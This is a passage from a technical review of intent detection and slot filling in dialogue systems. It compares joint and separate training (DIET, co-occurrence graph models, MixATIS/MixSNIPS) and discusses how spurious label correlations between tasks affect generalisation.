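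Sometimes the words of an utterance don't determine either the intent or the entity label, as in "play space invaders please". DIET predicts both labels from those same words, so joint training can't resolve the ambiguity. It may make the two predictions agree more often, which would raise whole-utterance accuracy, but Bunk and colleagues don't report that measure.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

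Inspecting the dataset showed that the pairing exists, but not that DIET used it. Bunk and colleagues did not retrain the model with the pairing weakened, and they did not report scores for each entity type, which would have shown whether the gain was concentrated in types tied to one intent.

Game names alone can't account for the gain. The first test fold has only 17 of them, and the joint model found about 38 more entities per fold. Even if the separate tagger had missed all 17, more than half of the gain would have to come from other entities.

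Liu and colleagues' results for Rasa's older tagger, which labelled entities independently of the intent, suggest where the rest might come from. The tagger's recall for all entities was about 69%, but it found only 17 of 50 names across the five types that can follow "play" (games, songs, audiobooks, radio stations and podcasts), including 7 of 17 game names. These names were clearly hard to label without knowing the intent. The tagger also missed 10 of 35 currency names and 9 of 16 words that users wanted defined, and both types sound closely tied to one kind of request. These types account for 52 misses in total, enough in principle to cover a gain of 38. DIET's separate tagger was considerably better than the older one, though, so it probably missed fewer of them.

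The intent comparison has a different problem because the two models differ in architecture as well as training labels. Bunk and colleagues' best intent-only model used ConveRT embeddings and no transformer layers, while the joint model had two layers. ConveRT already supplies a vector for the whole sentence, and an intent classifier may do best with that vector unchanged. A tagger has more use for layers that relate each word to its neighbours. The joint model must use the same transformer for both tasks, so the small drop in intent performance could come from that compromise. An intent-only model with two transformer layers would have shown whether the drop came from the layers or from joint training, but Bunk and colleagues don't report one.

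The DIET paper doesn't give the settings of the entity-only model, but differences in features probably don't explain the entity gain. The 14 joint models covered sparse features alone and various combinations with GloVe, BERT and ConveRT, with and without masking. Their entity F1 ranged from 83.88 to 86.06, so even the weakest, which had no pre-trained embeddings, beat the entity-only model's 82.57.

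The main rival explanation is that any useful extra training signal would have improved the encoder, whether or not particular intents and entities went together. Intent labels could teach it which words matter in a request, or keep it from memorising the training examples. The masking loss offers a rough comparison, since it adds a training signal without adding any labels:

| Features in the joint model | Entity F1 without masking | Entity F1 with masking |
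|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 83.88 | 85.12 |
| Sparse and GloVe | 84.89 | 86.04 |
| Sparse and BERT | 85.26 | 84.64 |
| Sparse and ConveRT | 86.04 | 86.04 |

In the first two rows, masking added more than a point, so a general training signal can improve entity recognition. With ConveRT, which Bunk and colleagues used in their best joint model, masking added nothing. That counts somewhat against the rival explanation, because the intent labels seem to have helped in a way that extra training on word prediction did not. But intent labels are human judgements about what a request means, so they could improve the encoder in ways that word prediction can't, even if intent and entity labels aren't tightly paired.

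The test folds contain the same pairings as the training data, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. Only requests that break the pairing, such as purchases of games, could do that.

There is therefore good evidence that joint training improves entity recognition, and the pairings of intents and entities plausibly explain part of the gain. Showing that the model learned a shortcut would require testing it on data where those pairings change, and Bunk and colleagues didn't report such a test. They presented the result as a trade-off between the two tasks and a reason to let developers configure the model, and they didn't describe the correlation as a fault.

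### Other comparisons of joint and separate training

Later work has repeated half of the DIET comparison. Okur, Sahay and Nachman (2022), in *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System*, used DIET with ConveRT in a game that teaches young children mathematics. Their dataset had 1,927 utterances and 14 intents. Without entity labels, intent F1 was 95.59. They then added entity labels in three ways:

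| Source of the entity labels | Intent F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.59 | – |
| A general-purpose entity recogniser | 94.70 | 72.82 |
| Manual labelling for this game | 94.91 | 97.12 |
| Automatic labelling with a knowledge graph | 94.76 | 92.64 |

Okur and colleagues note that the small drop in intent scores agrees with the DIET paper. They describe the same model throughout and mention no change to the transformer, so the drop probably doesn't depend on removing it. The general-purpose labels hardly fitted the children's game, yet they lowered intent scores about as much as the careful manual ones. This suggests that the drop comes from sharing the encoder in general, not from a misleading pairing between particular labels. However, the differences are less than a point, and the scores are reported without spreads. Okur and colleagues also trained no entity-only model, so they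 could not check the larger of DIET's two effects.

*Joint Intent Detection And Slot Filling Based on Continual Learning Model* (2021) gives a possible reason why joint training lowers performance. Slot filling needs precise information about each word and its position, while intent detection depends on the overall meaning, so a shared encoder may suit one of the tasks less well than a separate encoder would. Researchers are still working on this problem, and Li and Zhu designed *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* partly to handle interference between the tasks.

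The table puts the older gains on ATIS and SNIPS beside the DIET results, with intent error rates converted to accuracy.

| Comparison | Data | Intent score, separate → joint | Entity F1, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lane, encoder-decoder | ATIS | 97.98 → 98.43 | 95.78 → 95.87 |
| Liu and Lane, recurrent network with attention | ATIS | 97.65 → 98.21 | 95.75 → 95.98 |
| Chen and colleagues | SNIPS | 98.0 → 98.6 | 95.8 → 97.0 |
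| Bunk and colleagues | NLU-Benchmark | 90.90 → 90.18 | 82.57 → 86.04 |
| Okur and colleagues, manual labels | Children's game | 95.59 → 94.91 | not compared |

The entity gains on ATIS are too small to mean much. Liu and Lane also reported average scores for their separate taggers, which were about 0.3 points below the scores in the table, so the choice of run changed the scores more than joint training did.

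The SNIPS gain is larger, but Chen and colleagues did not report the spread of their scores and tested the separate models at only one training length, 30 passes through the data. Over 10 to 40 passes, the joint model's slot F1 ranged from 96.0 to 97.0, so its lowest score was only 0.2 points above the separate model's 95.8. Joint training still scored higher at 30 passes, but part of the 1.2-point gain may be due to when training stopped.

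DIET's entity gain is much larger than any of these, perhaps partly because separate models already scored above 95 on ATIS and SNIPS, which left little to improve. The NLU-Benchmark also covers many more kinds of request than either, so knowing the kind may rule out more of the possible entities. Bunk and colleagues did not compare joint and separate training on ATIS or SNIPS, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the model.

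*Hierarchical Multi-Task Natural Language Understanding for Cross-domain Conversational AI* (Vanzo, Bastianelli and Lemon, 2019) presents HERMIT, an earlier joint model for the NLU-Benchmark. HERMIT splits each intent into a scenario and an action, and predicts the scenario, action and entities in successive layers. Each layer passes information to the next, so the entity tagger uses what the intent layers have computed. HERMIT reached an entity F1 of 84.74, against 76.78 for Rasa's older software. Vanzo and colleagues credited its layered, multi-task design for the higher score, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

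Vanzo and colleagues also removed parts of HERMIT to see what each contributed, but never trained the tasks separately. One of those parts is a set of "shortcut connections", which carry the original word vectors past the lower layers and are unrelated to shortcut learning. In a version without self-attention, removing these connections lowered entity F1 from 84.35 to 82.43 and left intent F1 almost unchanged. The tagger seems to have needed the original word vectors as well as the intent layers' output, although Vanzo and colleagues say the differences were not statistically significant.

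*A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (2020) provides evidence for the opposite influence, from entities to intents. It tested Rasa and three commercial services. Two intents each had their own entity type, CommitHash for FixCommit and JiraTicket for BuggyCommit. Only 10% of FixCommit queries and 7% of BuggyCommit queries contained words unique to the intent, yet Rasa and IBM Watson both scored 100 on FixCommit and 94.7 on BuggyCommit. The study's explanation is that some platforms feed the entity types they find into the intent classifier.

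That explanation fits the figures, but a classifier could also learn to recognise commit hashes without any entity label, because they are long strings of letters and digits. The study didn't test queries that mention a commit hash for another purpose, so the high scores don't show whether the classifiers would confuse those queries with FixCommit.

### Reports from Rasa's users

In the Rasa user forum thread *Does setting entity_recognition*, a developer asks whether turning off one task affects the other. The respondent recalls no experiment in which joint training did much harm, and considers the pairings of intents and entities useful. For example, a product entity appears in orders but would be strange in a message asking whether the assistant is human, and the respondent argues that two separate models would lose the chance to learn this. The advice is reasonable for an assistant whose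 users mention products only when ordering, but becomes risky when they start to mention products in complaints or returns.

Another user, Christian, describes a worse experience in the thread *DIETClassifier prone to changes in nlu data*. Christian's team had a chatbot with more than a thousand automated tests. Adding a single training example to one intent caused several failures in entity recognition, and changes to the entity data disrupted intent classification. The team switched to two separate models and found them more robust and easier to maintain. Someone replied that the problem was new and asked whether particular intents and entities were strongly correlated in the data.

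Christian's report can't show that correlated labels caused the failures. The shared encoder could spread a change from one task to the other, but retraining a neural network can alter some predictions even when the data stays the same, and Christian gives no scores for either setup. The report is still a good reason to rerun the entity tests after editing the intent examples.

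## Models built to use the link between intents and slots

Bunk and colleagues turned to label correlations only afterwards, to explain DIET's gain on entities, but other researchers have built models to exploit them from the start. This makes sense because an intent usually stands for something the software can do, and the slots are the details it needs to do it. A function that books a restaurant takes a party size but not a song title. Part of the link between intents and slots therefore comes from the design of the product, and a model that doesn't use it loses information. In statistical terms, Weld and colleagues say, a joint model has to learn which slot labels to expect given the intent, and which intents to expect given the slots.

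The correct slot label for a phrase sometimes depends on the intent. *Enhancing Slot Tagging with Intent Features for Task Oriented Natural Language Understanding* (Hariharan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its corrections to the SNIPS test set. The original annotators had given "find heat wave" the intent SearchScreeningEvent, a search for film showings, and had tagged "heat wave" as a movie_name. Hariharan and colleagues changed the intent to SearchCreativeWork, a search for any kind of creative work, and changed the slot to object_name to match.

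### Giving the tagger the name of the intent

Hariharan and colleagues extended the joint BERT model so that its tagger receives the predicted intent as text:

1. BERT processes the utterance, and the intent classifier predicts an intent such as SearchCreativeWork.
2. The system adds "#" and the intent's name to the end of the utterance, and BERT processes the longer text. Each word's vector can now reflect the name of the intent.
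3. BERT splits the name into several pieces, so the system adds up or averages their vectors to get one intent vector.
4. The system combines the intent vector with each word's vector, and the tagger uses the result to predict a slot label.

The experiments covered three ways of combining the intent vector with the word vector. Concatenation puts the intent vector after the word vector, which doubles the length from 1,024 numbers to 2,048. Addition sums the two vectors number by number. Transformation passes the combined vector through an extra trained layer.

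They tested these methods on SNIPS, ATIS and a private set of 9,000 requests made to the Gallery app through Bixby, Samsung's assistant. Each cell gives whole-utterance accuracy, then slot F1.

| Method | SNIPS | ATIS | Bixby Gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: intent name added to the text only | 92.86 / 97.07 | 87.46 / 96.02 | 90.9 / 97.8 |
| Concatenation, summed pieces | 94.00 / 97.49 | 86.79 / 95.26 | 92.2 / 97.8 |
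| Concatenation, averaged pieces | 92.43 / 97.02 | 88.69 / 96.26 | 93.3 / 98.3 |
| Addition, summed pieces | 93.00 / 97.13 | 87.46 / 95.85 | 90.8 / 97.8 |
| Addition, averaged pieces | 92.86 / 97.18 | 88.47 / 96.01 | 92.6 / 97.7 |
| Transformation, summed pieces | 92.71 / 97.13 | 87.68 / 95.87 | 90.5 / 97.0 |
| Transformation, averaged pieces | 93.57 / 97.07 | 88.35 / 96.06 | 92.1 / 97.7 |

The best method on each dataset raised whole-utterance accuracy by 1.1 points on SNIPS (eight of 700 utterances), 1.2 points on ATIS (eleven of 893) and 2.4 points on Bixby Gallery. Concatenation with summed pieces was best on SNIPS but worst on ATIS, while concatenation with averaged pieces was best on ATIS and Bixby Gallery but worst on SNIPS. With six methods and small test sets, one may well beat the baseline by a point through luck. The best SNIPS model also had a conditional random field, which the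 baseline lacked.

The baseline already received the intent's name, so the table compares ways of using the intent and doesn't measure the value of knowing it. The closest comparison for that is with the original joint BERT model, which had no intent name in its input. It scored 92.8 / 97.0 on SNIPS, about the same as the baseline, and 88.2 / 96.1 on ATIS, slightly better than the baseline. The scores come from separate papers with different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but adding the name to the text seems to have done little by itself. The shared encoder may already have carried most of that information.

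Hariharan and colleagues say the methods had less effect on ATIS because its slots are mostly independent of its intents. At least eight ATIS intents share their labels for departure and arrival cities. For example, "Give me flights from pittsburgh to baltimore" and "what airlines fly between boston and atlanta" have different intents but the same two slots, so the intent doesn't help a tagger distinguish the departure city from the arrival city. This explanation fits the results for slot F1, where the best gain was 0.24 points on ATIS and 0.42 on SNIPS, but not those for whole-utterance accuracy, which rose slightly more on ATIS.

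Feeding the predicted intent to the tagger also brings back the weakness of a pipeline, where a wrong intent can cause a wrong slot. Whole-utterance accuracy doesn't reflect these slot errors, because an utterance with the wrong intent already counts as a failure whether or not its slots are correct.

### Counting which labels occur together

Song and colleagues gave their model the correlations directly, as a table of counts. They used two datasets, MixATIS and MixSNIPS, whose utterances often contain several requests. Qin, Xu and colleagues (2020) built these datasets in *AGIF* by joining utterances with different intents from ATIS or SNIPS, using "and" or a similar phrase. About 30% of the resulting utterances have one intent, 50% have two and 20% have three. Without duplicates, MixATIS has 13,162 training and 828 test utterances, and MixSNIPS has 39,776 and 2,199.

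Song and colleagues' co-occurrence graph has a node for every intent and every slot label. The weight of the link from label i to label j is P(j | i) in the training set:

A(i, j) = Count(i, j) / Count(i)

Suppose 1,000 utterances have the intent AddToPlaylist, and 600 of these also have the slot entity_name, which covers song titles. The weight from AddToPlaylist to entity_name is 600/1,000 = 0.60. If entity_name occurs in 750 utterances altogether, the weight in the other direction is 600/750 = 0.80. Each label also links to itself with a weight of 1, but intents don't link directly to other intents, or slots to other slots.

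A graph network uses these weights to pass information between labels. Each label starts with a vector, which the model builds partly from the current utterance and partly from features it learned across the training set. The network then updates all the vectors at once:

H′ = Â H W

The rows of H are the label vectors, and W is a matrix that the model learns. The matrix Â contains the link weights, each divided by √(dᵢ dⱼ), where d is the total weight of all the links from a label. If AddToPlaylist has a total of 1.9, entity_name has a total of 2.0, and the link between them has a weight of 0.80, the new vector for entity_name includes the AddToPlaylist vector with a weight of 0.80 / √(2.0 × 1.9) = 0.41. The new vector for a slot therefore contains information about the intents it usually accompanies. The intent and slot predictors then compare the updated label vectors with the words.

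Song and colleagues perform this update only once. A second round would pass information between intents through any slot they share, and the researchers considered that information irrelevant.

One example from Song and colleagues begins "add born free to fresh r&b", where "born free" could be a song or a performer. An earlier model, GL-GIN, mislabeled it, but their model correctly chose entity_name. They attribute this to AddToPlaylist occurring more often with entity_name than with artist. That preference helps when someone adds a song, but SNIPS also contains "add lisa m to my guitar hero live playlist", where "lisa m" is an artist.

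### Gains in whole-utterance accuracy

GL-GIN was the best earlier model on both datasets. The last row of the table comes from a version of Song and colleagues' model that links every intent to every slot with equal weight.

| Model | MixATIS: intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Whole utterance | MixSNIPS: intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Whole utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GL-GIN | 76.3 | 88.3 | 43.5 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 75.4 |
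| Song and colleagues | 75.0 | 88.5 | 48.2 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 75.9 |
| Same model, equal weights | 72.7 | 83.9 | 39.0 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 72.5 |

The co-occurrence model got about 39 more MixATIS utterances entirely right than GL-GIN, but only about 11 more on MixSNIPS, a difference that could easily be chance. Song and colleagues suspect that the gain was larger on MixATIS because it has many similar labels, such as airline_code and aircraft_code, which the counts help to separate. This is compatible with Hariharan and colleagues' point about ATIS. The city slots go with many intents, but rarer slots may be tied to only a few.

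It may seem odd that whole-utterance accuracy rose by 4.7 points on MixATIS while slot F1 barely moved and intent accuracy fell. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose "play space invaders" could mean three things:

| Intent | Slot label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| play_game | game_name | 0.40 |
| play_music | song_name | 0.35 |
| play_music | album_name | 0.25 |

A model that chooses each label separately predicts play_music, which has a total probability of 0.60, and game_name, which has 0.40. That pair never occurs, so the model never gets the whole utterance right. A model that chooses the most likely pair predicts play_game and game_name, and gets the whole utterance right 40% of the time. Its intent accuracy is 40%, compared with 60% for the first model, and both models have a slot accuracy of 40%.

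A general version of this result applies to predicting several labels at once. According to *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020), a model needs to capture the dependence between labels to do well when every label must be right, but in theory it doesn't need to when each label is scored separately. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) reports that models that capture this dependence have often done better under separate scoring too, which suggests that predicting labels together has other benefits.

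The same paper distinguishes labels that are correlated across a dataset from labels that are still correlated given the input. "Book a table for four" makes both the intent and the party size obvious, so knowing that they often occur together adds nothing. Song and colleagues' weights measure only the correlation across the dataset, so they can't show how much of it remains useful once the model has processed the words.

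### What the ablation removed

Replacing the co-occurrence weights with equal ones lowered whole-utterance accuracy by 9.2 points on MixATIS and 3.4 points on MixSNIPS. Song and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is essential to the model. The comparison probably exaggerates its value, because the version with equal weights did worse than GL-GIN on both datasets, so the equal links may themselves have lowered accuracy.

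Equal weights may have made the intents hard to tell apart. MixATIS has 18 intents and 117 slot labels, so with equal weights each intent has 118 links, including one to itself, and each slot has 19. If Song and colleagues scaled these links in the usual way, an intent's own vector enters its update with a weight of 1/118, or 0.008, while each of the 117 slot vectors enters with a weight of 1/√(118 × 19), or 0.021. Every intent then receives the same mixture of slots and keeps very little of its own vector. Removing the graph altogether, or shuffling its weights among the labels, would have been a fairer test.

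The model's lead over GL-GIN on MixATIS was 1.1 points with 10% of the training data, 0.5 points with 50%, and 4.8 points with 70%. This is surprising because background knowledge usually helps most when examples are scarce. Song and colleagues explain that a larger training set gives more accurate counts.

A model can also learn the link without a table of counts. *MISCA* (Pham, Tran and Nguyen, 2023) uses attention layers to pass information in both directions between intents and slots. It reached whole-utterance accuracy of 53.0% on MixATIS and 77.9% on MixSNIPS, and removing those layers lowered accuracy by 9.0 and 5.2 points. This ablation is easier to interpret because it removes the connection instead of replacing it with a poor one, although it also makes the network smaller.

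Pre-trained encoders seem to reduce the benefit of explicit counts. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with RoBERTa as the encoder, Song and colleagues' model scores 52.5% on MixATIS and GL-GIN scores 50.1%, while both score 82.6% on MixSNIPS. Pham and colleagues report 53.6% on MixATIS for GL-GIN with RoBERTa, which would put it ahead of Song and colleagues' model.

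Using one task to guide the other has lasted better than the table of counts. The best MixATIS score in Wu and colleagues' survey, 66.7%, comes from a 13-billion-parameter language model whose training prompts include the correct labels for one task as a guide to the other.

### The tests keep the same pairings

Each test set comes from the same source as its training set, so these gains don't measure how the models perform when the pairings change. The graph's weights also stay fixed after training. If users began adding artists to playlists more often than songs, the model would still favour songs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that small or noisy training sets would produce a poor graph, but even a graph that matches its training data perfectly can be wrong about later requests. Measuring this requires a different test, such as one with slot combinations that are absent from training.

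One argument for these models is that real requests have a stable structure. People booking flights in the early 1990s named the cities they were flying between, and people still do. If a product's functions accept only certain details, the possible pairings of intents and slots can't change until a developer changes the software. Designing a model to ignore these patterns would cause regular, avoidable mistakes, and the change it guards against might never come.

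This reply is convincing for pairings fixed by the product's design, but a co-occurrence weight doesn't distinguish those from pairings that reflect users' habits. A weight of 0 between play_game and party_size could mean that the game function can't accept a number of players, or only that nobody in the training data gave one. A weight of 0.60 between AddToPlaylist and entity_name reflects what people happened to ask for. The developer knows which pairings are impossible and which are just uncommon, but the model receives only the weights. The case for using co-occurrence is therefore strongest for a product with a narrow, settled set of functions, such as a photo gallery. It is weaker for a general assistant that keeps gaining functions, especially when new ones reuse old slots.

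### Co-occurrence that comes from joining requests

Some of the co-occurrence in MixATIS and MixSNIPS comes from how the datasets were built rather than from users. *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (February 2026) shows that each MixSNIPS intent appears about equally often with every other intent, because Qin and colleagues joined the requests at random. One utterance combines a request to add Sara Hickman to a playlist with a question about whether it will be stormy in Aurora.

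The proportions of utterances with one, two and three intents are enough to calculate how often two MixSNIPS intents should occur together. Of every 100 utterances, 30 have one intent, 50 have two and 20 have three, which makes 190 intents. Each intent in a two-intent utterance appears with one other, and each in a three-intent utterance appears with two, so the average is (100 + 120) / 190 = 1.16 others per intent. Divided evenly among the six other intents, that gives a probability of about 0.19 that an utterance with AddToPlaylist also has GetWeather.

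These chance pairings also affect the links between intents and slots. If half of all weather requests name a city, the pairings alone give the link from AddToPlaylist to city a weight of about 0.10, which comes entirely from how the dataset was put together.

*Group is better than individual* (Xing and Tsang, 2022) uses a graph that can also link intents to each other. It adds a link when P(j | i) is at least 0.4 and a stronger kind of link when it is at least 0.9. Random joining gives a probability of 0.19 in MixSNIPS, well below the lower threshold, so the graph should have no links between intents on that dataset.

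Li and Zhu joined requests differently to make two new datasets, MultiATIS and MultiSNIPS. They kept the same proportions of one, two and three intents, but joined two requests only if BERT gave a high enough probability that one would follow the other in ordinary text. In MultiSNIPS, AddToPlaylist often appears with PlayMusic, and BookRestaurant with GetWeather. These pairings sound more natural, but they are based on BERT's probabilities rather than on records of what users ask for. One published example joins a request for a meal in "NM" in 19 hours with a request for the weather there in one minute.

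The joining method changed which older model scored higher. The table gives whole-utterance accuracy. Qin and colleagues introduced AGIF with the Mix datasets, and GEMIS is Li and Zhu's own model.

| Model | MixATIS | MultiATIS | MixSNIPS | MultiSNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIF | 40.8 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| GL-GIN | 43.5 | 58.3 | 75.4 | 53.0 |
| GEMIS | 53.4 | 71.5 | 87.4 | 91.5 |

GL-GIN beats AGIF on both Mix datasets and loses to it on both Multi datasets. Li and Zhu think GEMIS benefits from the relationships between intents in the new data. That is possible, but the datasets also differ in size and in the requests they contain, and GL-GIN's performance drops so sharply on MultiSNIPS that its training may have gone wrong. Each Multi dataset also has its own training set, built in the same way as its test set, so these results don't show how well a model performs when the pairings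 change between training and use.

Between training and testing, *BlendX* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) changed the wording that joins the parts of an utterance, but not the pairing of labels. The Mix datasets use only "and", "and then", "and also" and a comma. Yoon and colleagues suspected that models were counting these connectives to work out how many intents an utterance had. They built new datasets with more varied joins, including "before", "after" and no connective, and tested two intent classifiers, TFMN and SLIM, without slot filling.

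| Trained on | Tested on | TFMN intent accuracy | SLIM intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixSNIPS | MixSNIPS | 95.68 | 95.97 |
| MixSNIPS | BlendSNIPS | 52.51 | 93.51 |
| BlendSNIPS | BlendSNIPS | 94.93 | 95.73 |

TFMN lost 43 points when the requests were joined in different ways. It still scored 95.32% on the part of BlendSNIPS that uses the original four connectives, so the requests themselves did not cause the drop. After training on the varied ways of joining requests, it regained almost all of the lost points.

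The two models' designs probably explain the difference. TFMN first predicts the number of intents and then picks that many, so a wrong count makes the answer wrong. SLIM decides on each intent separately and depends less on the count. On the ordinary MixSNIPS test, their scores differed by only 0.3 points.

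## A controlled experiment with two correlated tasks

None of the joint models described so far was tested on data where the correlation between intent and entity labels changed. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on simpler tasks. They argue that joint training makes a model more likely to use one task's features to predict another task's labels. They built two datasets with controlled correlations between the labels. None of their datasets contains intents or entities, so the results apply to dialogue systems only by analogy.

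### Causal factors and label-label confounders

Hu and colleagues treat an input as the product of underlying factors. In a photograph, these might be an animal's shape, its colour and the background. A task's causal factors are the ones tied to its label by the nature of the task, and all other factors are non-causal for that task. Once a predictor has the causal factors, the others should add nothing:

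P(label | all factors) = P(label | causal factors)

A factor can be causal for one task and non-causal for another. If one model learns to recognise both cows and scenes, the background is causal for the scene task but not for the cow task. The shared encoder has to represent the background for the scene task, so the cow predictor can use it as a shortcut.

A label-label confounder is a factor outside the model that determines how strongly two tasks' labels are correlated, and it can differ between datasets. Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, give the example of labelling hats and scarves in photographs taken indoors. The season affects which clothes people wear together, so a model trained on photographs from one season may learn a pairing that fails in another. In a dialogue dataset, the confounder could be the questions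 researchers gave to crowd workers.

### Why the best predictor uses both factors

The central result of Hu and colleagues concerns two tasks, A and B. Each task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and the two tasks' labels agree with probability m. Each task has its own factor, which follows a normal distribution centred on a positive value when the label is +1 and on the negative of that value when the label is −1. In the version below, the centres are +1 and −1, the variance is 1, and the values of the two factors are a and b.

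The log-odds of A's label are the logarithm of P(+1) / P(−1), so a positive number favours +1. They come from four steps:

1. A's own factor is e^(2a) times as likely under +1 as under −1, so it contributes 2a.
2. If A's label is +1, B's label is +1 with probability m and −1 with probability 1 − m. The likelihood of b is then proportional to m e^b + (1 − m) e^(−b).
3. If A's label is −1, the two probabilities swap, which gives (1 − m) e^b + m e^(−b).
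4. The logarithm of the ratio between these two likelihoods is what B's factor contributes.

log-odds = 2a + log( [m e^b + (1 − m) e^(−b)] / [(1 − m) e^b + m e^(−b)] )

When m = 0.5, the top and bottom of the ratio are equal, so the second term is zero and B's factor has no effect. For any other value of m, the best predictor of A uses B's factor. The published proof inverts the final ratio, which reverses the sign but doesn't affect this conclusion. The 2023 paper *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* applies a very similar theorem to meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

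Suppose m = 0.9 and b = 1. The ratio is 2.483 / 0.603 = 4.12, and its logarithm is 1.42. If A's factor is −0.5, it contributes −1, so B's factor is enough to reverse the prediction. The table shows the result when m then falls to 0.1, so that the labels usually disagree.

| Predictor | From A's factor | From B's factor | Log-odds | P(A's label is +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned when m = 0.9 | −1.00 | +1.42 | +0.42 | 60% |
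| A's factor only | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 27% |
| Correct when m = 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.42 | −2.42 | 8% |

The learned predictor still gives +1 a probability of 60%, although the correct figure is now 8%.

A predictor that uses only A's factor is right 84.1% of the time, averaged over all inputs, whatever the value of m. Adding B's factor raises accuracy to 88.8% while m stays at 0.9, but the same predictor scores 67.7% when m falls to 0.1. The second predictor would therefore score almost five points higher than the first on an ordinary test, then lose 21 points when the correlation changed.

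B's factor can't outweigh strong evidence from A's factor. However large b becomes, it contributes less than log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, so it can't reverse a prediction when a is above 1.1 or below -1.1. The shortcut therefore causes errors on inputs where the task's own evidence is weak.

Hu and colleagues also show that a model can give B's factor some weight even when m = 0.5, if the training set is small enough for chance patterns to matter. More data reduces this ordinary overfitting, but not the reliance on B's factor when m = 0.9.

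### Results on Multi-SEM and Multi-MNIST

The first synthetic dataset, Multi-SEM, closely follows the theorem. It has two tasks with two labels each and separate Gaussian factors, and the probability that the two tasks' labels agree differs between the training and test sets.

The second, Multi-MNIST, puts two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to identify the left digit and the right digit. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, with 10,000 images of each. Hu and colleagues randomly split the pairs 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so no pair in the test set appears in training. On average, each left digit appears with six of the ten right digits during training. A model that learns to use the left digit to narrow down the right one will therefore tend to rule out the correct answers on the test set.

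They measured reliance on the wrong factors with a spurious score. For each factor, they calculated how much a tiny change in it would alter the model's output for the correct label, ignoring the direction of the change, and added this up over the examples. The score is the non-causal factors' share of the total:

spurious score = sensitivity to non-causal factors / sensitivity to all factors

If the total is 6 for the left digit and 2 for the right one, a left-digit classifier has a score of 2/8, or 0.25.

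| | Multi-SEM, separate | Multi-SEM, joint | Multi-MNIST, separate | Multi-MNIST, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Accuracy after the correlation changed | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

The joint models fitted the training data slightly better, so their lower accuracy afterwards wasn't due to trouble learning two tasks at once. As Hu and colleagues predicted, they also had higher spurious scores, nearly double on Multi-SEM.

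Joint training explains only part of the problem on Multi-MNIST, though. The separately trained models had a score of 0.261, about four-fifths of the joint model's. Their accuracy was 10.7 points lower on the new pairs than in training, while the joint model's was 14.1 points lower. The two methods' accuracies differ by 2.8 points, only about one and a half times the spread reported for each score.

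The comparison also lacks an ordinary test on new examples that keep the old correlation. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the changed correlation and how much from overfitting. The spurious score helps, but it measures how sensitive the output is to a factor, not how many mistakes the factor causes.

Hu and colleagues then increased the number of tasks from two to eight. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 71.9% with joint training and from 87.4% to 79.7% with separate training. The spurious scores rose to 0.594 for joint training and 0.435 for separate training, so the separately trained models also relied more on the wrong factors. Hu and colleagues label these results Multi-SEM, but the figures for two tasks are identical to those for Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which dataset they describe.

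### Separate models see the same input

The derivation does not involve joint training. As with DIET, a separately trained model receives the same input, so with enough data it should also learn to use B's factor.

Hu and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that, in separate training, nothing links A's label to a non-causal factor. But correlated labels create that link, because A's label tends to match B's label, and B's label determines B's factor. The theorem therefore shows that a shortcut is available to both kinds of model, so any difference between them has to come from what their encoders learn.

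A joint encoder must represent B's factor because task B depends on it. A separate encoder can drop it, and some evidence suggests that networks do drop useful features. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks trained on images in which two features, such as shape and colour, both predicted the label perfectly. The networks always represented one feature much more clearly than the other. Sometimes the weaker feature was harder to recover than before training.

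However, a separate encoder may drop the relevant feature instead of the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a network trained on one simple task, the spurious feature can eventually suppress the relevant one. A second task that needs the relevant feature might help preserve it. The strength of the correlation also matters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut is easier to learn when it predicts the correct label more reliably, so a separate encoder seems less likely to drop B's factor when m is close to 1.

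Makino and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They left training unchanged and altered how the system chooses its answers. Their method picks the pair of labels, y and y′, that maximises

log P(y | x) + log P(y′ | x) − α log P(y, y′)

Here x is the input, P(y, y′) is how common the label pair is in the training data, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly to discount common pairs. Song and colleagues used co-occurrence counts to favour common label pairs, whereas this method uses them to remove that preference.

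Suppose 45% of the training photographs show a hat and a scarf, 45% show neither, 5% show only a hat and 5% show only a scarf. For a new photograph, the networks give a hat a probability of 0.95 and a scarf 0.60. With α = 0, the system chooses both, since 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 is more than the 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for a hat alone. With α = 1, it divides each product by how often that combination appears in the training photographs. The results are 0.57 / 0.45 = 1.3 for both and 0.38 / 0.05 = 7.6 for a hat alone, so it chooses only the hat.

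Makino and colleagues tested the correction on photographs of people and of indoor scenes. They simulated new conditions by reweighting the test examples so that different pairs of labels became common. The correction helped more when the frequencies of the pairs changed more, about equally for networks that shared layers and for pairs of networks trained separately. If training the networks separately had kept out the other task's cues, the correction should have helped them less.

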